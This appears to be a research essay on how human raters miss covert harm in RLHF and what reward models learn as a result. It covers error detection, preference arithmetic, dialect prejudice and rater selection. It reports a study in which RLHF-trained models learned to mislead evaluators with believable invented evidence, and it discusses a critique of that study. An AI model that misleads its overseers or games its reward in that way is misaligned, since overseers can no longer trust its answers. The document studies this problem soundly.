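A typical preference form combines even more than the single screen did, because one answer has to cover accuracy, style, usefulness and harm. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what such an answer captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, so the experiment can't show how much weight people give it.

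Separate questions help, but people don't answer them entirely independently. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some replies that a model had written to a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less true than the others. People still marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their bad impression of the whole reply apparently affected their answers to the specific questions. A good impression might do the same, so a rater who enjoyed a lively newsletter article may be less inclined to find an insinuation in it.

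### Confident wording and short deadlines

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to sound either cautious or assertive. Crowdworkers checked the replies for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. These are the shares of replies in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of reply | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
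|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive replies contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if all their reports were correct, the crowdworkers found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary replies and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. Knowing what they were testing may have influenced the researchers' own checks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Assertive replies also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good replies may just sound more assertive.

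The models are old and made far more mistakes than current ones, but there is no obvious reason people would now be less impressed by a confident tone. A factual error is different from a covert harm. The closest parallel is probably the savings advice that favours one bank, where a rater has to doubt an authoritative answer before thinking to look for what it left out.

The low figures may reflect a lack of time. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but Hosking and colleagues paid them 60 pence for each pair of replies, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour. That suggests a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for several kinds of error in two replies.

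RLHF itself may make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF didn't make the model any better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people wrongly approved answers by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The study compared models before and after RLHF. It didn't compare short and long deadlines, so it doesn't show how much extra time would help.

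### Ratings that depend on the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues investigated whether people's ratings follow the meaning of a text or its wording. They used harm ratings that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected for *PluriHarms*. A hundred people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate chatbot answer would be. The median session took 65 minutes and included 60 other questions, so a typical participant spent less than half a minute on each prompt.

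The dataset contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. A rater who judges the meaning should rate both prompts in a pair similarly, but in 16.7% of 281 cases the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The most striking pair was about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. One prompt asked how to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms". The other asked how to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. One person rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. The average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, so people generally saw the second wording as less harmful. A rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily take maximising power output as something an engineer might want to do.

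The other two pairs are weaker evidence. In the security pair, one prompt is a question about how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other is a request for detailed steps without that condition. A careful rater could reasonably treat these differently. In the other pair, one prompt is about the degrees that Goldman Sachs executives usually hold and the other is about where its chief executive studied. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Of the 47 large gaps, 42 come from the reactor and security pairs.

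People can be inconsistent about outputs too. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same polite answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points, and concluded that in 25 of them the person probably had no real opinion to express. Because they selected cases with large differences, the 44 cases don't show how common the problem is.

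### Are inconsistent raters too lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases harm ratings downward. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this variance by the variance expected in a random selection of the same person's ratings, so a lower ratio means more consistent ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65.

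The measure mostly avoids treating people as consistent just because they rate everything as very harmful. Their ratings also vary little across the whole dataset, which keeps the ratio near 1. A different problem is that Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme may deserve very different ratings.

Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. One rater gives all five a 90, and another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance within the theme is 0 for the first rater and 800 for the second. If a random selection of ratings would have a variance of 800 for both raters, the ratio of within-theme variance to random variance is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The measure counts the second rater as inconsistent because they distinguished mild prompts from severe ones. The first rater is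 also harsher, with an average of 90 instead of 50, so the measure can produce a link between inconsistency and leniency even if everyone's judgments are stable.

The example is extreme, since Li and colleagues aimed for almost two-thirds of the prompts to be of middling severity. But people still rated a prompt about how a school records grades 28.4 on average, and one about the personal details it keeps on pupils 51.1. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that the second prompt should get a higher rating. If both prompts belong to the same theme, a rater who rates the second one higher gets a worse score for consistency.

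The reported 18.6% of majority verdicts that flip is also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when only the more consistent raters voted, and another 11 changed when only the less consistent raters voted. The total is 28, or 18.67%, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons, although the paper describes it as the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five people, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Any group that rates harm 13 points higher would push some borderline prompts over that threshold, whether or not its judgments were better.

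All these harm ratings are for prompts, so they are limited evidence about covert harm in outputs. A harmless question like "How do I choose a savings account?" can still get a biased answer. The study is decent evidence that quick harm ratings are noisy and depend partly on wording. It doesn't show that consistent raters would notice more insinuations, or that removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues say is still an open question.

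### What better instructions could fix

Naming a problem makes people take it into account. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers who checked a list of errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. A developer could use this effect by asking raters whether a reply favours one company, or what it implies about the people it mentions.

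Specific questions may be especially useful for covert harm, because people seem to picture fairly physical dangers when they think about harm in general. Li and colleagues found that prompts associated with self-harm, crime or danger to children tended to get higher ratings, while those associated with psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. Raters who use their own idea of harm, as Anthropic's did, might notice an insult to the new neighbours and still give it little weight.

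But a question only helps raters who know enough to answer it. Any adult knows that people pay rent, so asking what the café feedback leaves out might be enough for raters to notice that rent is missing from the budget. Asking what "cosmopolitan financiers" implies won't help someone who has never come across the phrase. Even a list of possible meanings didn't help most of the crowdworkers in Kruk and colleagues' dog-whistle test. For the reactor prompts, raters probably need both a clearer definition of harm and an explanation of what boron does.

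Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge. A rater can't tell from an answer about savings which bank runs the chatbot, but the rating form could include the bank's name. The raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* see reference notes alongside each reply, so they don't have to rely on intuition. For coded language, such notes are likely to be more useful than permission to search the web, because raters who might look up a surprising statistic have no reason to look up a code they don't recognize.

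## What does a reward model learn when some raters miss the harm?

A reward model learns only which output won each comparison, so the effect of a missed harm depends on how many raters missed it and which output they chose. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many raters must notice a harm before the reward model scores the harmful output lower.

### How many raters have to notice

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. For two outputs A and B that answer the same prompt, it is

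P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. A gap of 0 means that raters are equally likely to choose either output, and a gap of +1 means that they choose A about 73% of the time.

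Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities best fit the raters' choices. If A wins a share p of a large number of comparisons with B, A's score minus B's settles at ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when A wins more than half.

Suppose A is an answer about savings accounts that quietly favours the bank behind the chatbot, and B is a fair comparison of several banks. A is slightly more appealing because it ends with a clear recommendation. A share q of raters notice the slant, and they choose A with probability h. The rest miss it and choose A with probability m. Overall, A wins with probability

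qh + (1 − q)m = m − q(m − h)

A gets the higher reward when this is more than ½. As long as m is larger than h, that happens when

q < (m − ½)/(m − h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters who miss the slant choose A 60% of the time (m = 0.6) and raters who notice it choose A 5% of the time (h = 0.05). The threshold is then 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. If fewer than 18% of raters notice the slant, the reward model learns to give the slanted answer a higher score.

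A small gap in reward can make a large difference to the language model. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, and the strength of this penalty is called β. In theory, if training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). The table continues the illustration with β = 0.1:

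| Raters who notice | Comparisons A wins | Reward gap | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | +0.41 | multiplied by about 58 |
| 10% | 54.5% | +0.18 | multiplied by about 6 |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 | divided by about 14 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | divided by about 1,500 |

If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model would choose A over B about 86% of the time when 10% of raters notice the harm, and about 7% of the time when 30% notice. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, so the real shifts from 50% are probably smaller. Even so, a narrow majority among raters can lead to a much larger majority in the model's answers.

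With a threshold of 18%, a fairly small group of alert raters could outweigh everybody else. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of people reported bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, which would be above the threshold, and 14.6% did when it also hid the persuasion, which would be below it. The threshold rises quickly if the harmful output is more appealing. If raters who miss the slant choose A 75% of the time, at least 36% of raters have to notice it, and if they choose A 90% of the time, at least 47% do.

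The threshold also rises if people who notice the harm don't mind it much. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, eight of the 25 people who recognised flattery still preferred the flattering reply. Setting h to that share (0.32) and keeping m at 0.6 gives a threshold of about 36%. Ten of the 19 who recognised the undisclosed source still preferred that reply, which puts h above one half, so the harmful output wins even if every rater notices.

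The calculation also treats one pair in isolation, whereas a real reward model learns from many thousands of pairs and applies what it has learned to new ones. This can help the model learn about harm that some raters miss. Suppose raters who miss the insinuation about the Mill Road flats like lively prose. If the dataset also contains lively paragraphs that insinuate nothing, the model can learn that lively prose is good and insinuation slightly bad, because the only raters who react to the insinuation dislike it. This won't work if the model can't distinguish an insinuation from an ordinary remark, or if people like the harm itself, as they do with flattery.

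### Random mistakes and shared blindness

Raters also make random mistakes, which do much less damage than a blind spot that many raters share.

Suppose again that 10% of raters notice the slant, but the other 90% choose at random. Then m is ½ and the threshold is zero. A wins 45.5% of comparisons, and the reward gap is −0.18. This signal is weak compared with the gap of about −2.9 if everyone noticed, but it still has the right sign. If the other 90% instead slightly prefer A, choosing it 60% of the time, the gap becomes +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

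Collecting more data solves the problem of careless raters, but not of raters who lean towards A. About 500 comparisons are enough to distinguish 45.5% from an even split fairly reliably, so a developer could recover the preference for B even from very careless raters. The same number of comparisons from raters who lean towards A would make the developer equally confident that A is better.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a more general version of this. They treat a rater's judgment of an output as the output's average value to people plus an error. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then under fairly mild conditions the reward model ranks outputs by average value. Raters who overlook covert harm violate the same-distribution condition, because they overrate the harmful outputs but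 judge the harmless ones correctly.

### An intense objection counts as one vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues focus on hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. One example is whether a rater noticed a harm. Another is the rater's identity, because developers usually pool everyone's choices without including who made them in the input.

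Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for students from low-income families. A minority may need that information to see how they can afford college. Because the chatbot learns from its users' choices, it comes to mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users and very bad for a few.

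The same can happen with an insinuation. Suppose ten people compare two versions of the newsletter article. For nine of them, the lively version with the remark about the new families is one point better than the plain version. The tenth lives in the Mill Road flats and thinks it is 50 points worse. The lively version is 4.1 points worse on average, but it wins nine comparisons out of ten, so the reward model scores it about 2.2 points higher. The tenth person would have made the same choice if they had found the remark only a little tasteless.

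Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two outputs, preference learning on pooled data ranks them by Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another output. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from all the outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

A Borda count can partly reflect how strongly raters object. For example, raters might also see a third version of the article that is harmless but clumsy. The 60% who miss the insinuation rank the versions lively, plain, clumsy. The 40% who notice it rank them plain, clumsy, lively. The lively version beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The plain version beats the lively one only 40% of the time but always beats the clumsy one, so it has the highest average, 70%. The minority's first choice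 wins because their rankings also show that they would accept even clumsy writing to avoid the insinuation.

Developers can't rely on the Borda count to match the average value of outputs. Many preference datasets contain only two outputs per prompt, so the Borda count is just a majority vote. Even with many outputs, comparisons show only the order of a person's preferences, not how strong they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of outputs from comparisons alone, however much data it has.

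Asking for numerical ratings would solve the problem in theory, because a model trained to predict ratings learns their average. The tenth reader could then give the lively version a very low score. But numerical ratings give the most influence to people with the most extreme opinions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. A rater who detests the new families could use the same scale to push the average the other way.

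Researchers have proposed having the reward model predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor is dividing the raters. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, without labeling which comparisons were about helpfulness and which about harm. Given pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers used the bottom end of the predicted range as the score, the better of their two versions did so only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

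The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the researchers used the middle of the range instead, both versions did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model. The approach seems promising for covert harm that a minority of raters notice, since a developer could inspect the outputs with the widest ranges. But if almost nobody notices a harm, raters will appear to agree and the range will be narrow.

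### Wrong answers that sound right

Rewarding whatever raters approve of may also produce outputs whose faults are harder to find. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why people wrongly approved more answers after RLHF. On questions about long stories, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. People used the full three minutes allowed per answer both before and after RLHF, so the extra mistakes don't seem to come from a lack of effort.

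The training probably wasn't realistic, which weakens this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and describe several serious problems. The reward model scored answers about a story without having the story. The language model had only the beginning, which didn't contain enough information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it isn't surprising that it learned to give answers that sounded right.

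Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the three settings with complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They still found none when they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model in the other two settings. They accept that the risk is real and has appeared in products trained on users' reactions, which is roughly what happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

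The original study therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people. But its faulty setup resembles covert harm fairly well. A reward model that was never given the story is in a similar position to one trained by raters who have never heard of a code or don't know which bank runs the chatbot. In both cases, the scores can depend only on how good an answer sounds.

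### Dialect prejudice in trained models

Researchers have also looked for covert prejudice in finished models, mostly by studying how models react to dialects. In the best-known experiments, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and standard American English, and measured which adjectives each model was likely to use for the writer (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard counterpart begins "I am so happy". In the strictest version of the test, the paired tweets had the same meaning, and no version of the test mentioned race.

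The models were prejudiced against people who tweeted in African American English. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with them included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English.

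Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human feedback had apparently improved what the model said about African Americans when the prompt mentioned them, but had not improved its judgments of people who wrote in the dialect.

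This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI changed other things between them. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a better-controlled test by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset with three different methods, and measured its associations before and after. None of the methods changed its covert associations much, whereas its associations with openly named racial groups were easier to shift. Training for longer, using two other preference datasets, or starting with a different model, Mistral 7B, also made little difference to the covert associations.

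Llama 3's associations were also less one-sided than those Hofmann and colleagues had found. It linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, that they trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and that the preference data had nothing to do with dialect, so there was no strong reason to expect it to remove this kind of prejudice.

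Newer models still show dialect prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgments about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. The models judged Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, more favourably than standard American English for tenants but less favourably for closer living arrangements. So the models seem to react to a dialect's prestige as well as its association with Black speakers. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

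### What reward models do with dialect

If raters' choices caused the prejudice, we would expect to find it in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of outputs where the better one was already known. They then used a set of rules to translate the prompts and outputs into African American English. On average, the reward models were four percentage points less accurate on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

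Some of the mistakes involved harmful outputs. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but it preferred the output that gave a PIN when the same exchange was in African American English.

All 17 reward models also scored the standard English outputs higher than their translations into African American English, often by a wide margin. But rule-based translations can sound unnatural, which may have lowered their scores. On tweets and other texts written by people, six reward models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two had no clear preference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so neither test establishes whether reward models penalize African American English itself in chatbot answers.

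Reward models also preferred replies in standard English when the prompt was in African American English. This preference would make a chatbot less likely to reply in the user's dialect, though not everybody would call that a harm. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

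Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found even less consistency. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard English and in African American English. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores for the two versions, but which version scored higher depended on the task. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher when it was in African American English. All the differences were small.

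These differences may not affect a language model at all. Bradley–Terry scores matter only in comparison with other outputs for the same prompt. A reward model that scores every answer to a prompt in African American English 0.4 points lower would still rank those answers in the same order. The lower accuracy that Mire and colleagues found is more worrying, because it means the order was sometimes wrong.

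### Raters, pretraining or prompts?

Most of the evidence suggests that dialect prejudice comes from pretraining, the initial training on text from the web. Barnhart and colleagues found covert associations in models that had not had any preference training. Some of the models that Abdullah and Orji tested had not had any either. Yang found that nine pretrained models all had more trouble predicting text in African American English than the same text in standard English, though this difference in skill is not necessarily prejudice. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect is also rare in training data, at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

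Studies of other biases have more mixed results. Two of them used versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from several stages of its training. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) traced the parts of the network associated with social bias and found that their distribution hardly changed after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the total share of bias it measured rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end of training. Most of the growth was in a shallower kind of bias, while what the paper calls deep bias stayed close to its original level. Later training can evidently add some biases even if it leaves older ones largely unchanged.

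The prejudice came from pretraining, but that doesn't explain why preference training failed to remove it. The web is full of open racism too, yet human feedback improved what models say about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and train against it, but that common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

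The choice of prompts and pairs seems to matter. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo that went through the same stages of training. During preference training, one version learned from pairs of chat replies and acquired a preference for harmless options. The other learned from pairs of good and bad reasoning and didn't acquire the preference. The two versions differed in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that preference training mainly changes the behaviour its pairs are about.

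Adding more dialect to the prompts may not be enough. Barnhart and colleagues translated almost 75,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset into African American English and trained Llama 3 on them. The model's associations shifted a little towards African American English in general, but the overall pattern remained. The translated pairs still rewarded helpful and harmless answers, but didn't train the model to treat speakers of different dialects alike.

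Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, took a more direct approach. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement was less reliable when the model saw both versions together, where they had originally found the most bias. So suitable training data can reduce covert prejudice, at least in part, but ordinary preference data isn't suitable.

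The raters had hardly any chance to see this prejudice, so these results don't show that they were unable to recognize it. A rater compares two answers to one prompt, but dialect prejudice appears when a model answers the same question differently for two speakers, and each answer may look reasonable by itself. If a model suggests a job as a cook to one applicant and as an economist to another, even a perfectly sensitive rater would have nothing to flag in either conversation. The dialect studies are therefore good evidence that preference training can leave a covert prejudice in place, but poor evidence about the 18% threshold or any other.

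The threshold applies more naturally to insinuations, hidden advertising and flattery, which a rater can find in a single output. To test it, researchers could collect choices on the same pairs from raters who missed the harm and raters who knew about it, then train a reward model on each set. None of the studies described here did this, so the claim that a reward model's preference reverses when raters miss the harm still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

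## Would a different pool of raters notice more?

The slanted savings answer can earn the higher reward if too few raters notice the slant, so a developer could try hiring people who are more likely to notice it. Developers already select their raters, but mostly for other qualities.

### How developers have chosen raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers judged applicants on four things:

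- Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
- Applicants ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Applicants wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7.
- Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

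The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content about many groups, but said it could not legally choose contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked the fourth question instead. The question measures confidence more than skill, since people who have never come across a coded phrase don't know they would miss it. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Most of them were probably in the out-group for American dog whistles, and working carefully would not have changed that.

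*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project at the chipmaker Nvidia, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks, work experience in software engineering for programming tasks, and fluency for tasks in languages other than English. General tasks, which would include a newsletter article, had no comparable requirement. The paper also mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors.

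These qualifications, even fluency, have little to do with knowing coded language. Nvidia also removed harmful content, bias and stereotypes before the rating began, so it didn't design the dataset to teach harmlessness. Raters would have had no particular reason to look for an insinuation that got past this filter.

If one of them had noticed it anyway, Nvidia would probably have discarded the objection before training the reward model. Nvidia collected three to five ratings for each pair, from −3 (the first output is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. It dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose four raters prefer the lively newsletter paragraph and give the pair a 2, while a fifth sees what the paragraph insinuates about the new families and gives the pair a −3. Nvidia would keep three of the 2s. If only three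 people had rated the pair, two giving it a 2 and one a −3, Nvidia would have dropped it.

The vendor for an earlier Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others, and the filtering as a whole discarded about half of the ratings. This makes the high agreement in such datasets hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they attribute this partly to removing outliers.

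### Does selecting for agreement copy the researchers' blind spots?

Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT's models became more politically biased after RLHF. They say the exact cause is unclear but note that OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers, which is an obvious way for the researchers' outlook to get into the data.

Covert harm could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose a screening test contains 100 texts, and the researchers marked 10 of them as harmless because they missed an insinuation in each. Two applicants each agree with the researchers on 81 of the other 90 texts. The applicant who also misses the insinuations scores 91%, and the one who spots all ten scores 81%. A developer that hires the highest scorers will prefer the applicant who missed the same insinuations as its researchers.

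Agreement tests also remove careless raters, which is the usual defense of them. Somebody who flagged half of the texts at random would score about 50%. In this example, a cutoff of 75% would exclude that applicant and keep the other two, so a modest cutoff does much less damage than ranking applicants by agreement. OpenAI's procedure was between these two, with a soft cutoff and a preference for people who did well on everything.

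Developers can also detect careless raters without checking whether they agree with others. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, excluded 19 of 123 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice to see whether their answers change. These checks won't identify a diligent rater who has never heard of a code. To find such raters, researchers could ask applicants to explain any disagreements with the answer key. An applicant who flags "cosmopolitan financiers" and can explain the history of the phrase should gain marks, even if the text is labelled harmless in the key.

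### What a panel of five can catch

A developer could ask more people about each output instead of looking for better raters. Suppose each rater independently has a 15% chance of noticing a covert harm, which is close to the 14.6% of people who reported bias when the chatbot in the book experiment hid its persuasion. The chance that at least one of five raters notices is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. The chance that a majority notices is only 2.7%, so a majority vote would catch far fewer harms than a single rater.

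A developer could act on any single flag instead, but this has a price. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, the panel will raise at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of them. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 outputs, 50 of them covertly harmful:

| Flags needed to act | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28 of 50 | 215 of 950 |
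| Two | 8 of 50 | 21 of 950 |
| Three (a majority) | 1 of 50 | 1 of 950 |

The single-flag rule makes the panel more suspicious than one rater, but also better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. The d′ is about 0.6 for one rater and 0.9 for the panel.

Even raters who rarely notice anything can help to decide which outputs an expert should check. Instead of rejecting the 243 flagged outputs, the developer could send them to an informed reader who catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. This reader would confirm about 25 harmful outputs and raise 11 false alarms. Given 243 outputs chosen at random, the same reader would find about 11 harmful ones.

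These calculations are optimistic because they assume that raters notice harms independently of one another. Five people with similar backgrounds may all recognise only the same 15% of harms. The panel would then catch 15% under any of the three rules, so a panel gains most when its members know different things.

Suppose the developer replaces one of the five raters with someone who notices the harm 80% of the time. The chance that at least one rater flags it rises from 56% to 90%, but the chance that a majority does rises only from 2.7% to 9%. So recruiting better raters achieves little if the developer still decides everything by majority vote.

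### Who flags harm in diverse pools?

Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured how safety ratings vary between groups of raters. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. After exclusions, 104 raters remained, all in the United States, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Each rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A rater who answered "yes" to any question counted as having found the conversation unsafe.

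Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If about half of the conversations were unsafe by the experts' standard, as the sampling method suggests, the majority missed about 60% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. So a diverse pool can still pass a lot of text that experts reject.

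However, the raters may have noticed much of what they passed. The experts write Google's rating guidelines, and a reply that breaks a company rule on endorsing brands may seem acceptable to everyone else. The figures also cover both open and covert harm.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined these ratings with others from the same project, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In their most striking example, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% (about 16) called this unsafe, compared with 36% (about 9) of the 25 white raters. The researchers presumably chose this example because the gap was large.

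Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. South Asian women were considerably more likely than white raters to report a problem, whereas East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of white men. The effect of age is unclear because the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to the text, older raters give fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption, "unsafe" ratings decrease with age.

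Broad categories can also hide differences in experience. South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in the first round and an 11% chance in the third. Homan and colleagues attribute the drop to the different conversations in the third round. But the first round included raters in India, while the third used only raters in the United States, so the category may have covered rather different people.

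Li and colleagues give a better idea of how much raters' backgrounds matter overall, though they studied prompts rather than outputs. They recorded 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures for the 100 people who rated the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or danger to children, explained 27.3%.

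The small figure partly reflects how widely the prompts varied in severity. Still, the traits that did predict ratings don't suggest an easy recruitment policy. People who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race didn't predict ratings by itself. Liberal graduates were therefore not especially alert to harm in these prompts, though this may not hold for racial insinuations.

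Individual raters do still differ. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 25.4 points when it used average ratings to predict average ratings. People's past ratings apparently help predict how they will judge new prompts, which is a reason to test raters instead of guessing from their background.

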